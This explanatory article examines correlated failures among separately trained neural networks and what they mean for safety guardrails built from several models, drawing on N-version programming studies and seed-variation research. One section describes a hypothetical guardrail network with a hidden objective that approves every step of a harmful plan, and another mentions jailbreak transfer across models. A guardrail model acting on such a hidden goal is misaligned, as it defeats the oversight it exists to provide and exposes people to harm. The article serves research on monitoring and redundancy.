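# Correlated errors and representational convergence across independently trained neural networks

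## What does it mean to rely on several separately trained networks?

Correlated errors are mistakes that separately trained neural networks make on the same inputs more often than chance would produce. Representational convergence is the related tendency of such networks to encode their inputs in similar ways. Both matter for ensembles, in which people compare or combine the outputs of several networks for the same task in the hope that one network's output will reveal or correct another's mistake.

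Developers have long built ensembles to improve predictions, because the average of several is usually more accurate than a single one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that ensembling language models gave most of the benefit even when the models differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of their training data. Other ensembles are meant to give people confidence in an answer. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a feature that sends one question to two research agents, one built on OpenAI's GPT and the other on Anthropic's Claude, then keeps both reports and adds a summary of where they agree and disagree. In AI safety, the hope is that if several networks would all have to fail together before anything bad happened, it may not be necessary to prove that any one of them is safe.

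### Recipes, runs and seeds

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what the network does. Training begins with random weights. The training software feeds in examples, measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody specifies what the units should respond to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers of an image network might come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces inside the network.

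Large language models are trained in two stages. Pre-training on vast amounts of text takes weeks or months and produces a base model. Post-training then refines it with further examples and rewards for good outputs, and includes much of the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The same report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A developer who wants three networks to compare therefore has an obvious incentive to pre-train once and post-train three times, or to train one network and get the other two from someone else.

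Three terms help distinguish these possibilities. A training recipe is everything a developer chooses before training: the data, the architecture (the layout of the units and connections), the objective, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, and the post-training. A training run is one execution of a recipe, which produces one network. The random seed is the number that determines a run's initial weights and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (2025), for example, is a collection of 50 pre-training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Most of the runs developed similarly, but a few were outliers.

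Training a network twice with the same random seed can still produce different results. Graphics chips do many additions in parallel, the order of the additions can change from one run to the next, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on the order. These differences are small, but *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that randomness in low-level software libraries can produce as much variation among the finished networks as a new set of initial weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trace the sensitivity to a chaotic phase at the start of training, when even an extremely small disturbance reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect fades quickly as training goes on.

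### How separate is "separately trained"?

Two networks can therefore differ in anything from rounding errors to the company that built them. The table orders the cases from the smallest nominal difference to the largest.

| What differs | What the two networks may still have in common |
|---|---|
| Hardware randomness | The whole recipe and the seed |
| Random seed | The whole recipe |
| Post-training | The pre-training recipe, and often the very same base model |
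| Data | The architecture and the training method |
| Architecture | The developer, its data and its habits |
| Developer | Public web text, similar architectures, sometimes outputs of the same third model |

People use "independently trained" for every row of this table. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as independent if their random initial weights were independent, even if both saw the same data, and even if one was distilled from the other, meaning that its developers trained it to imitate the other's outputs. This definition suits the paper's purpose, which is to test whether one published model derives from another's weights. It is far too loose for safety, because a student model that counts as independent of its teacher may well have picked up the teacher's blind spots.

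Even networks from different developers can make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers give identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts, and concludes that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity.

The order of the table also doesn't have to match the order in behaviour. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to refuse harmful requests, then tried thousands of jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model comply anyway) on them. For each pair of models, they measured the correlation between which prompts worked, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Two copies of one base model, post-trained on the same examples in a different order,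 reached 0.984. Repeating the pre-training from the same seed, so that only hardware and software could differ, gave 0.844. A new pre-training seed gave 0.811, and a new seed with new pre-training data gave 0.779. Differences in hardware and software during pre-training therefore reduced agreement much more than a different post-training order did. In this experiment, models were alike because they came from the same pre-training run. By this measure, if a developer post-trains one base model three times, nearly the same jailbreaks will work on all three networks.

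### Three networks and one proposed action

The example from here on is an AI agent that proposes actions, such as running a command on a server or sending a payment, and a separate network that estimates the probability that each action would cause harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail of this kind, which can block an action when that probability is too high. Suppose a developer trains three such networks and allows an action only if all three classify it as safe.

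Say that each network misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same dangerous action is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Three networks that are each mediocre at catching harmful actions are together excellent at it. They also raise more false alarms. If each network wrongly blocks 1 in 100 harmless actions, again independently, the three together block about 3 in 100, a rate many developers would gladly accept.

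Ensemble-based assurance is the argument that a system is safe because several separately trained networks would all have to fail together. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) argue that a developer may have better grounds for believing that at least some models in a separately built group are safe than for vouching for any single one. They compare this to replicated servers and redundant memory, which keep working when some components fail, even if no engineer knows in advance which ones will. The approach is most appealing where inspection cannot help. For example, a model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security hole in a long program, in ways that are provably undetectable from the output alone. However, if all the models produce unsafe outputs for some prompt, so will the combination.

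The figure of one in a million holds only if the three networks' errors are independent. If all three miss the same 1 action in 100, the trio also misses 1 in 100, and the second and third networks add no protection. Each network's miss rate is the same in both cases, so testing the networks separately cannot show which case applies. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) shows that shared errors are a practical concern. The study tested four ensembles of three language models each on clinical questions. Some ensembles drew their members from one model family and others from several. In many of the high-risk errors, all three members gave the same wrong answer, which a rule requiring unanimity would not catch.

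### Failures that vary from run to run and failures that do not

Whether the trio works depends on what causes its failures. A seed-dependent failure appears in some runs of a recipe and not in others. For example, one network may learn a bad shortcut early in training, where a second run with different initial weights would have learned something else. The term also covers failures caused by hardware randomness. A data-determined failure appears in nearly every run, because the data and the recipe's biases produce it. In the simplest case, the training examples label a certain kind of fraudulent payment "safe", and all three networks learn that it is safe.

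Correct data can have the same effect less visibly, because data alone never determine how a network should treat new inputs. Many rules fit the same examples, and inductive bias is what favours one over the others. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes Mitchell's classic definition of it as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another beyond consistency with the training examples. In a neural network, it comes partly from the architecture and the optimiser.

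*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of fitting a high-degree polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, to points that lie on a straight line. Countless such curves pass through every point. Adding a penalty on the coefficients that grows with the power of x makes the fit use high powers only where it must. The result is the straight line, since it matches the data at the lowest penalty. Wilson argues that large neural networks have a comparable soft preference for simple solutions, and that this helps explain why they work as well as they do.

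The same preference is a problem for redundancy. Fitting the polynomial from three random starting points gives the same line each time. If the true relationship bends somewhere beyond the data, all three fits are wrong there in the same direction, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Neural network training runs do not all end in the same place, so the extent to which networks share failures is a matter of degree. A failure that appears in one run out of ten will appear in all three networks 0.1% of the time, while one that appears in nine runs out of ten will appear in all three 73% of the time.

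### Errors and hidden objectives

So far a failure has meant a wrong answer, but misaligned behaviour is a more worrying kind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition of it as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. A guardrail has a hidden objective if its outputs serve a goal that its designers did not specify and ordinary tests do not reveal. Misjudging a payment because the invoice is in an unfamiliar format is an ordinary error.

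Such a goal can arise without anyone planting it. For example, if developers train an agent to collect a coin in a video game and always place the coin at the far end of the level, running to the end earns the same reward as going for the coin. Both goals fit the training data, and inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified, and propose a training method for predictors that is meant to avoid it.

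The difference matters because an objective is consistent across queries, while errors are scattered. The harms that concern Bengio and colleagues are too elaborate to result from a single bad prediction. A predictor would have to underestimate harm across many queries in a coordinated way to cause one. They treat ordinary, uncoordinated mistakes as a separate problem that their safety guarantee does not cover.

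Suppose that a harmful plan takes 20 actions and succeeds only if the guardrail approves every one. If a single network misses 1 in 100 harmful actions, and its misses are independent, it lets the whole plan through with probability 1 in 10⁴⁰. The other two networks are hardly needed to protect against such misses. But a network with a hidden objective that the plan serves would classify all 20 actions as safe. It could be right about everything else, and its miss rate in ordinary testing might well be lower than 1 in 100.

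Using three networks should help here if the objective depends on the seed and only one network has it, because the other two will almost certainly block the plan at some point. But if the training recipe gives all three the same objective, they will all approve the same 20 actions without needing to communicate.

How much of the misbehaviour of current models is scattered? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to a model at least 30 times each and split its error into two parts:

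error = bias² + variance.

Bias here (unlike in "inductive bias") means the consistent pull towards a particular wrong outcome, and variance is the scatter around it. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, and on the hardest questions larger models were often no more consistent than small ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is mildly good news for anyone who relies on redundancy. However, the study sampled one fixed model repeatedly without retraining it. A mistake that a network makes every time counts as bias in this measure, but a network retrained with the same recipe might not make it. The result therefore does not show how far separately trained networks fail in the same ways.

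*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same issue for safety techniques stacked in layers, and argues that a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest can be more useful than one that fails less often. The same is true of the networks in the guardrail. A third network that misses 2 dangerous actions in 100, both of which the other two catch, helps more than one that misses only 1 in 100 if the other two also miss that action. A developer therefore has to ask which failures the three networks would share before trusting them together.

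## How much protection is left when failures are correlated?

If the guardrail's three networks share some of their mistakes, they protect better than one network but worse than three independent ones. How much better depends partly on how the developer combines their outputs.

Averaging is the simplest way. Suppose that each of N networks estimates the probability that an action would cause harm, and that each estimate is off by a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Let ρ, the error correlation, be the correlation between the errors of any two networks. The variance of the average of the N estimates is then

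(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Without correlation it would be σ²/N. The effective number of members is the number of independent networks whose average would be just as accurate, so it follows that

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Five networks with an error correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since a hundred are equivalent to only 1.66 and no number of them can exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67. The formula covers only the scatter in the estimates. If every network underestimates harm by the same amount, averaging them doesn't reduce that error.

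The guardrail in the running example blocks an action if any one network flags it, rather than averaging the networks' outputs, so it fails only when all three miss the same dangerous action. Looking at individual inputs helps to work out how often that happens.

### Why independent runs do not fail independently

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied programs that different people write for the same task. They imagined a population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. For neural networks, θ(x) is the chance that a new run of a training recipe produces a network that fails on x.

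Take two fresh runs and one particular input. Neither run influences the other, so the chance that both networks fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each comes up in use, gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single network, and E[θ]² is the joint failure rate we get by multiplying the failure rates of two networks, as in the one-in-a-million calculation for the guardrail. The true joint rate is higher by the variance of θ, which is positive unless θ is the same for practically every input. Some inputs are always harder than others, so even runs that share only the recipe will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

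Eckhardt and Lee illustrate correlated failure with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the 0.6 condition probably holds, which makes tails more likely on the second coin too. Similarly, if one network fails on an input, the input is probably hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) show in *Modelling software design diversity* that once one network has failed, the chance that another fails on the same input rises from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ], where θ is the probability of failure on a given input.

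The table shows three recipes whose networks all fail on 1% of inputs.

| θ(x) | One network fails | Two both fail | Three all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every input | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 on 2% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 1 on 1% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If θ is the same for every input, all three networks fail together on one input in a million. If θ is 0.5 on a few hard inputs and 0 on the rest, each added network halves the rate of joint failure, but three networks still fail together 2,500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. On inputs where θ is 1, every network fails, so adding more doesn't help.

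θ also makes it possible to define seed-dependent and data-determined failures precisely. A failure on input x is data-determined for a recipe if θ(x) is close to 1, and seed-dependent if θ(x) is above 0 but well short of 1. All of N networks fail on x with probability θ(x) multiplied by itself N times.

### Why one correlation is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failures coincide, and a small calculation supports them. Let θ be the probability that a network fails on a given input. If θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest, each network fails on 1% of inputs, two networks fail together on 0.5%, and the correlation between their failures is about 0.49. If θ is instead 1 on 0.5% of inputs and 0.005 on the rest, all three figures are about the same. Ten networks have an effective number of about 1.8 in both cases. But if any network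 can block an action, ten networks miss only 0.002% of dangerous actions in the first case and 0.5%, or 250 times as many, in the second.

The effective number therefore summarizes averages well but is a poor measure of a guardrail that needs only one network to flag a problem. If the shared failures depend on the seed, it can make such a guardrail look much weaker than it is. It can also hide a small set of failures determined by the data, which a comparison of two networks cannot distinguish from seed-dependent ones.

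With majority voting, adding voters makes a wrong majority less likely on inputs where θ is below 0.5 and more likely on inputs where θ is above 0.5. If θ is 0.6, for example, a majority vote among three networks fails 65% of the time, and a vote among very many fails almost always. Eckhardt and Lee constructed one case in which seven versions of a program did better than any larger number, because beyond seven the harm on the hardest inputs outweighed the gain on the rest. A rule that lets any single network block an action has no such threshold, but it raises more false alarms.

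Even mild variation in θ means that many more programs are needed to reach a very low failure rate. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs caused no failures, and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A single program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote would have needed five programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures had been independent, but it needed seventeen because θ varied.

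All these results assume that the runs are independent draws from the recipe, which is reasonable for networks trained from scratch with different seeds. The assumption is unreasonable for three networks post-trained from one base model, because they share that model's particular blind spots and will generally fail together at a rate higher than E[θ²].

The averages also apply only when inputs arrive as they do in ordinary use. An attacker who can choose the input needs only one harmful action for which θ is close to 1, even if such actions are rare and the average θ is low.

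### Two recipes instead of one

So far all the networks have come from the same recipe. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods, which in the case of neural networks means different recipes. If A and B are two recipes, each has its own function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that a network from A and a network from B fail together is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

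For two networks, A and B, from different recipes, the covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance can be negative and a variance can't, two networks from different recipes can be safer together than two that fail independently.

Suppose networks from group A fail half the time on 2% of inputs, and networks from group B fail half the time on a different 2%. Each network fails on 1% of inputs overall. Two networks from A would fail together on 0.5% of inputs, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. A network from A and a network from B would never fail together.

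Littlewood and colleagues describe one set of experimental programs in which Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation, but they call the case rather contrived and report a positive correlation in a more natural set. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Even so, two equally good recipes will almost inevitably differ in which inputs are hard for them, and any such difference makes a mixed pair better than a pair from one recipe.

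Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to distribute a limited number of methods among the versions in a system that needs only one working version. Other things being equal, it is best to use every method and spread them evenly, so five versions built with three methods should follow the pattern AABBC rather than AAABC. They found no such simple rule for majority votes among three versions, and in some constructed cases three different methods do worse than one method used three times.

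The condition that the methods be equally good matters. A second method may have quite different weaknesses from the first but be so much worse overall that its networks often fail on the inputs that are hard for the first method too. Two networks from the better method would then be the safer pair. Networks from two mediocre methods with different weaknesses can also be safer than any pairing from the two best methods.

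### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their values of θ because hardly anyone had measured how often separately written programs fail together. Knight and Leveson published the best-known measurement in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They were testing N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s in which several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the majority output is used. Airbus was already using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 aircraft, with a mechanism that disconnected the system if their outputs differed.

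Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. It used fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson had already corrected the ambiguities that an earlier experiment exposed in the specification. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different 200 for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

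Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Under the study's statistical model, this would have happened about 126 times if the failures had been independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Using programmers at two distant universities did not prevent shared faults either. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them.

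The faults show how this happens. One programmer used the wrong array index, an ordinary slip that caused 1,297 failures. Other mistakes were common to several programmers. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one, checking whether three points lay on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be 180 degrees but forgot that it could also be zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, perhaps because testing had already caught more of the careless slips than of the natural misconceptions.

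*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults behind joint failures in independently written programs. Many of the faults looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the programs, yet they caused failures on the same inputs. Similarly, two neural networks could fail together without having learned the same wrong rule.

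### The dispute, and whether redundancy pays anyway

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped originate N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise, not N-version programming done properly. They ran their own study of six programs under stricter rules and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

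Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA group had not tested for independence at all. They pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA experiment with 20 programs that had reached the same conclusion as theirs and whose team included one of their critics. On the question of independence, Knight and Leveson had the better evidence.

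But their data also support N-version programming. A single program failed on average on 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on at most about 0.00015% of inputs, more than 20 times less often than it did.

Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several diverse versions are considerably more reliable than the best single version developers can produce, and that they are worth the money in the long run, especially where failures are costly. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) accepts that reliability improves but argues that the gain is probably not worth the cost. It cites the computer scientist Lui Sha, who concluded that a project with a fixed budget should almost always build one program carefully rather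 than three less carefully.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch errors in the requirements. An AI developer faces the same trade-off when the budget for three networks could be spent on one larger or better-tested network. The better choice depends on how quickly extra work on a single network stops reducing its errors, and on how much of the remaining error is data-determined.

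Hatton's argument also concerns averages, but a developer has to trust one particular ensemble. Some of the three-program combinations from Knight and Leveson's experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A developer can only find out how reliable a combination is by testing it, which is feasible for modest claims. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, being 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. By the same reasoning, the guardrail's one in a million would require testing about 4.6 million realistic dangerous actions and blocking all of them.

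Testing each network for a 1-in-100 failure rate and multiplying the rates would take much less testing than measuring how often they all fail together, but it works only if the networks fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence for extremely reliable systems, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

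### When AI writes the versions

For decades, N-version programming was confined mainly to safety-critical systems because writing everything several times was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have started experimenting with them again. We can also learn about the models from these experiments, because neural networks with overlapping training data now write the versions.

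In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. The models came from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Forty-eight programs passed a 200-test screening, and 27 of these made no mistakes on a million inputs.

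The other programs' failures were correlated, with two or more programs failing together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the correlation, because most of the 115 expected joint failures come from one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The 17 programs written in Rust had 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence.

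One geometric mistake caused most of this. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie nearly on a line, this circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several different agents. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

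Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle condition seems to be hard rather than ambiguous. Some Gemini programs had trouble with a different part, comparing angles at limited precision, as did four of the students forty years earlier.

Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 68% of them never failed. The table compares the average benefit in this experiment and the two older ones.

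| Programs | Failure rate of one program | Failure rate of a majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students (Knight and Leveson) | 0.07% | 0.004% | about 17 times |
| 20 in the NASA experiment | 0.6% | 0.02% | about 30 times |
| 48 by AI agents (Ron and colleagues) | 0.039% | 0.013% | about 3 times |

The AI-written programs were the most reliable, but they gained the least from voting because many of them shared the circle mistake. The share of groups that failed is consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs having this mistake, which makes θ roughly 0.37 on the 419 inputs that expose it. Voting almost eliminated failures unique to one program, including those of the program with 10,469 failures, but it helped much less with the shared mistake. The worst groups of three failed on all 419 inputs. A rule that needed only one correct program would have done better, since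 only about 5% of the groups consist entirely of programs with the mistake.

The results for OpenAI's Codex also complicate the case for redundancy. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the screening failed on any of the million inputs, so a developer who had known to use Codex would have needed only one version.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) came to a similar conclusion on a broader set of tasks. Twelve models, mostly smaller or older than those in the coding-agent experiment, wrote programs for 224 competition problems in five languages. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the same T tests, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average by chance. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would share 1.2. On average across the problems, about 66% of pairs shared significantly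 more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs, about 72% did.

This baseline treats all tests as equally difficult, which Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation. It is a limitation for finding out why programs fail together. The limitation matters less for someone deciding whether to rely on several programs, because in Eckhardt and Lee's model, variation in difficulty is what makes independently written programs fail together.

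To measure what the correlation costs, Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness:

redundancy effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain if failures were independent.

Suppose that single programs solve 80% of problems completely, that a vote among independent ones would solve 90%, and that the actual vote solves 84%. The vote gains 4 of the possible 10 percentage points, so its effectiveness is 0.4. A value of 1 means that voting works as well as it would with independent failures, and 0 means that it adds nothing. Because the measure compares each group with its own members, it partly separates the benefit of diversity from the quality of the programs.

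Across all the models, the effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. When all the programs came from the same model, it fell to 0.27 and 0.24, so adding more programs from the same model makes little difference. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. The choice of models to combine matters a great deal, and the best pairing, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 with five programs.

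No mixture beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems for which it had passed the initial screening, and its strongest pairing solved 97%. This fits Sha's preference for one good version, but only where a developer can tell which version is best. Ordinary tests may not show which version is the best guardrail against failures that nobody has yet observed.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. This flaw caused different programs to fail different tests. A low error correlation on one set of tests can therefore hide a weakness that all the members share, and other inputs may trigger it in all of them at once.

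## What changes when only the random seed changes?

The simplest way to get several networks is to repeat the same training recipe with different random seeds. The resulting networks are usually almost interchangeable on ordinary tests, but they can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. This matters for guardrails because the most important actions to catch may well be unfamiliar.

### Many networks fit the same data

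Developers normally judge a network on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a recipe underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on such data, just as a system of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions.

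One illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. Let β be the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this rate, not β and D separately. Suppose the rate is 0.2 per day. A disease with D = 1 and β = 1.2 fits, and so does one with D = 20 and β = 0.25, but at the peak about 1.5% of the population has the disease in the first case and about 48% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started. The random seed plays the same role in a neural network.

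Some failures on new inputs are determined by the training data rather than the seed. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink doctors had used to mark lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted the label in the training data, so any network that scored as well as possible would use it, whatever its seed. Underspecification, by contrast, leads to seed-dependent failures, because the data favour no single solution and an arbitrary factor such as the seed determines which one the network learns.

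### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two studies from 2019 and 2020 showed how large the effect of the seed can be, in networks that are tiny by today's standards. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model widely used at the time, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It repeated the fine-tuning 100 times from the same pre-trained weights, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier.

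On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then gave them a harder test, with sentence pairs that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. The table shows three kinds of pair for which this gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50% on each. The last column applies the guardrail's rule to three of the networks.

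| First sentence → second sentence | Accuracy across 100 networks | Average | All three of a random trio fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% to 76% | 41% | at least 21% |
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% to 66% | 19% | at least 53% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% to 4% | 1% | at least 97% |

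The figures in the last column are calculated as if runs failed independently, so they are minimums. Using three runs would help a lot with the first kind of pair but hardly at all with the third, where almost every run had the same weakness. So whether a network relies on a given shortcut can depend on the seed for some inputs and be determined by the data for others.

All 100 networks also got the same 526 of the standard test's 9,815 examples wrong. A typical network made about 1,550 mistakes, so about a third of its mistakes were shared by all the others. Some of the 526 examples have questionable labels, so the networks may have been right on those, but others require counting or knowing how long a forearm is.

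D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 50 different seeds on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones, so a developer could not have used it to identify the robust networks.

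They also tested the networks on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two networks disagreed on 51% of these images on average, compared with 16% on ImageNet, but they still shared many mistakes. Average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, so on average two networks could both be right on at most 26% of the images. Since they agreed on 49%, they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

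D'Amour and colleagues also tested for gender stereotypes. They pre-trained BERT five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether each network rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks, even though all 100 had performed about equally well on the rating task.

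### Why runs end in different places

We can think of the possible settings of a network's weights as points on a landscape, where the height at each point is the loss, or the network's error on the training data. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. The landscape has many valleys of about the same depth, and the seed helps determine which one a run ends in.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks within and between valleys of the loss landscape. Snapshots from a single run made similar predictions, even when their weights were far apart. Networks trained from different initial weights had similar accuracy but made noticeably different predictions. Fort and colleagues also tried ways to get variety with less compute, such as randomly switching off units in one trained network. These variants made predictions close to the original's, so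 a developer who wants networks with different errors has to retrain. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), people commonly use five networks, because the total compute rises with each one and the benefit shrinks.

Networks in different valleys can still behave the same way. If we swap two units in a layer, along with all their connections, the weights change but the network computes the same function. Kwok and colleagues tested whether this could explain the differences between runs. They reordered the units of one network to match another as closely as possible, but this did not lower the ridge between the two valleys. Better matching methods might still lower it, but they think it more likely that the networks had learned different functions.

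In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used the 100 BERT networks from McCoy and colleagues to link valleys in the loss landscape to particular shortcuts. Two networks with weights A and B are in the same valley if the loss stays low along the straight line between them, αA + (1 − α)B, with α between 0 and 1. If the loss rises in the middle, a ridge separates them.

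The networks fell into two main groups with a ridge between them. Those in the smaller group mostly relied on word overlap and ignored sentence structure. Those in the larger group tended to use structure, but for a different shortcut, treating any complete clause in the first sentence as true. This shortcut wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Networks that avoided one shortcut tended to use the other, so a pair with one network from each group should catch more mistakes than a pair from the same group.

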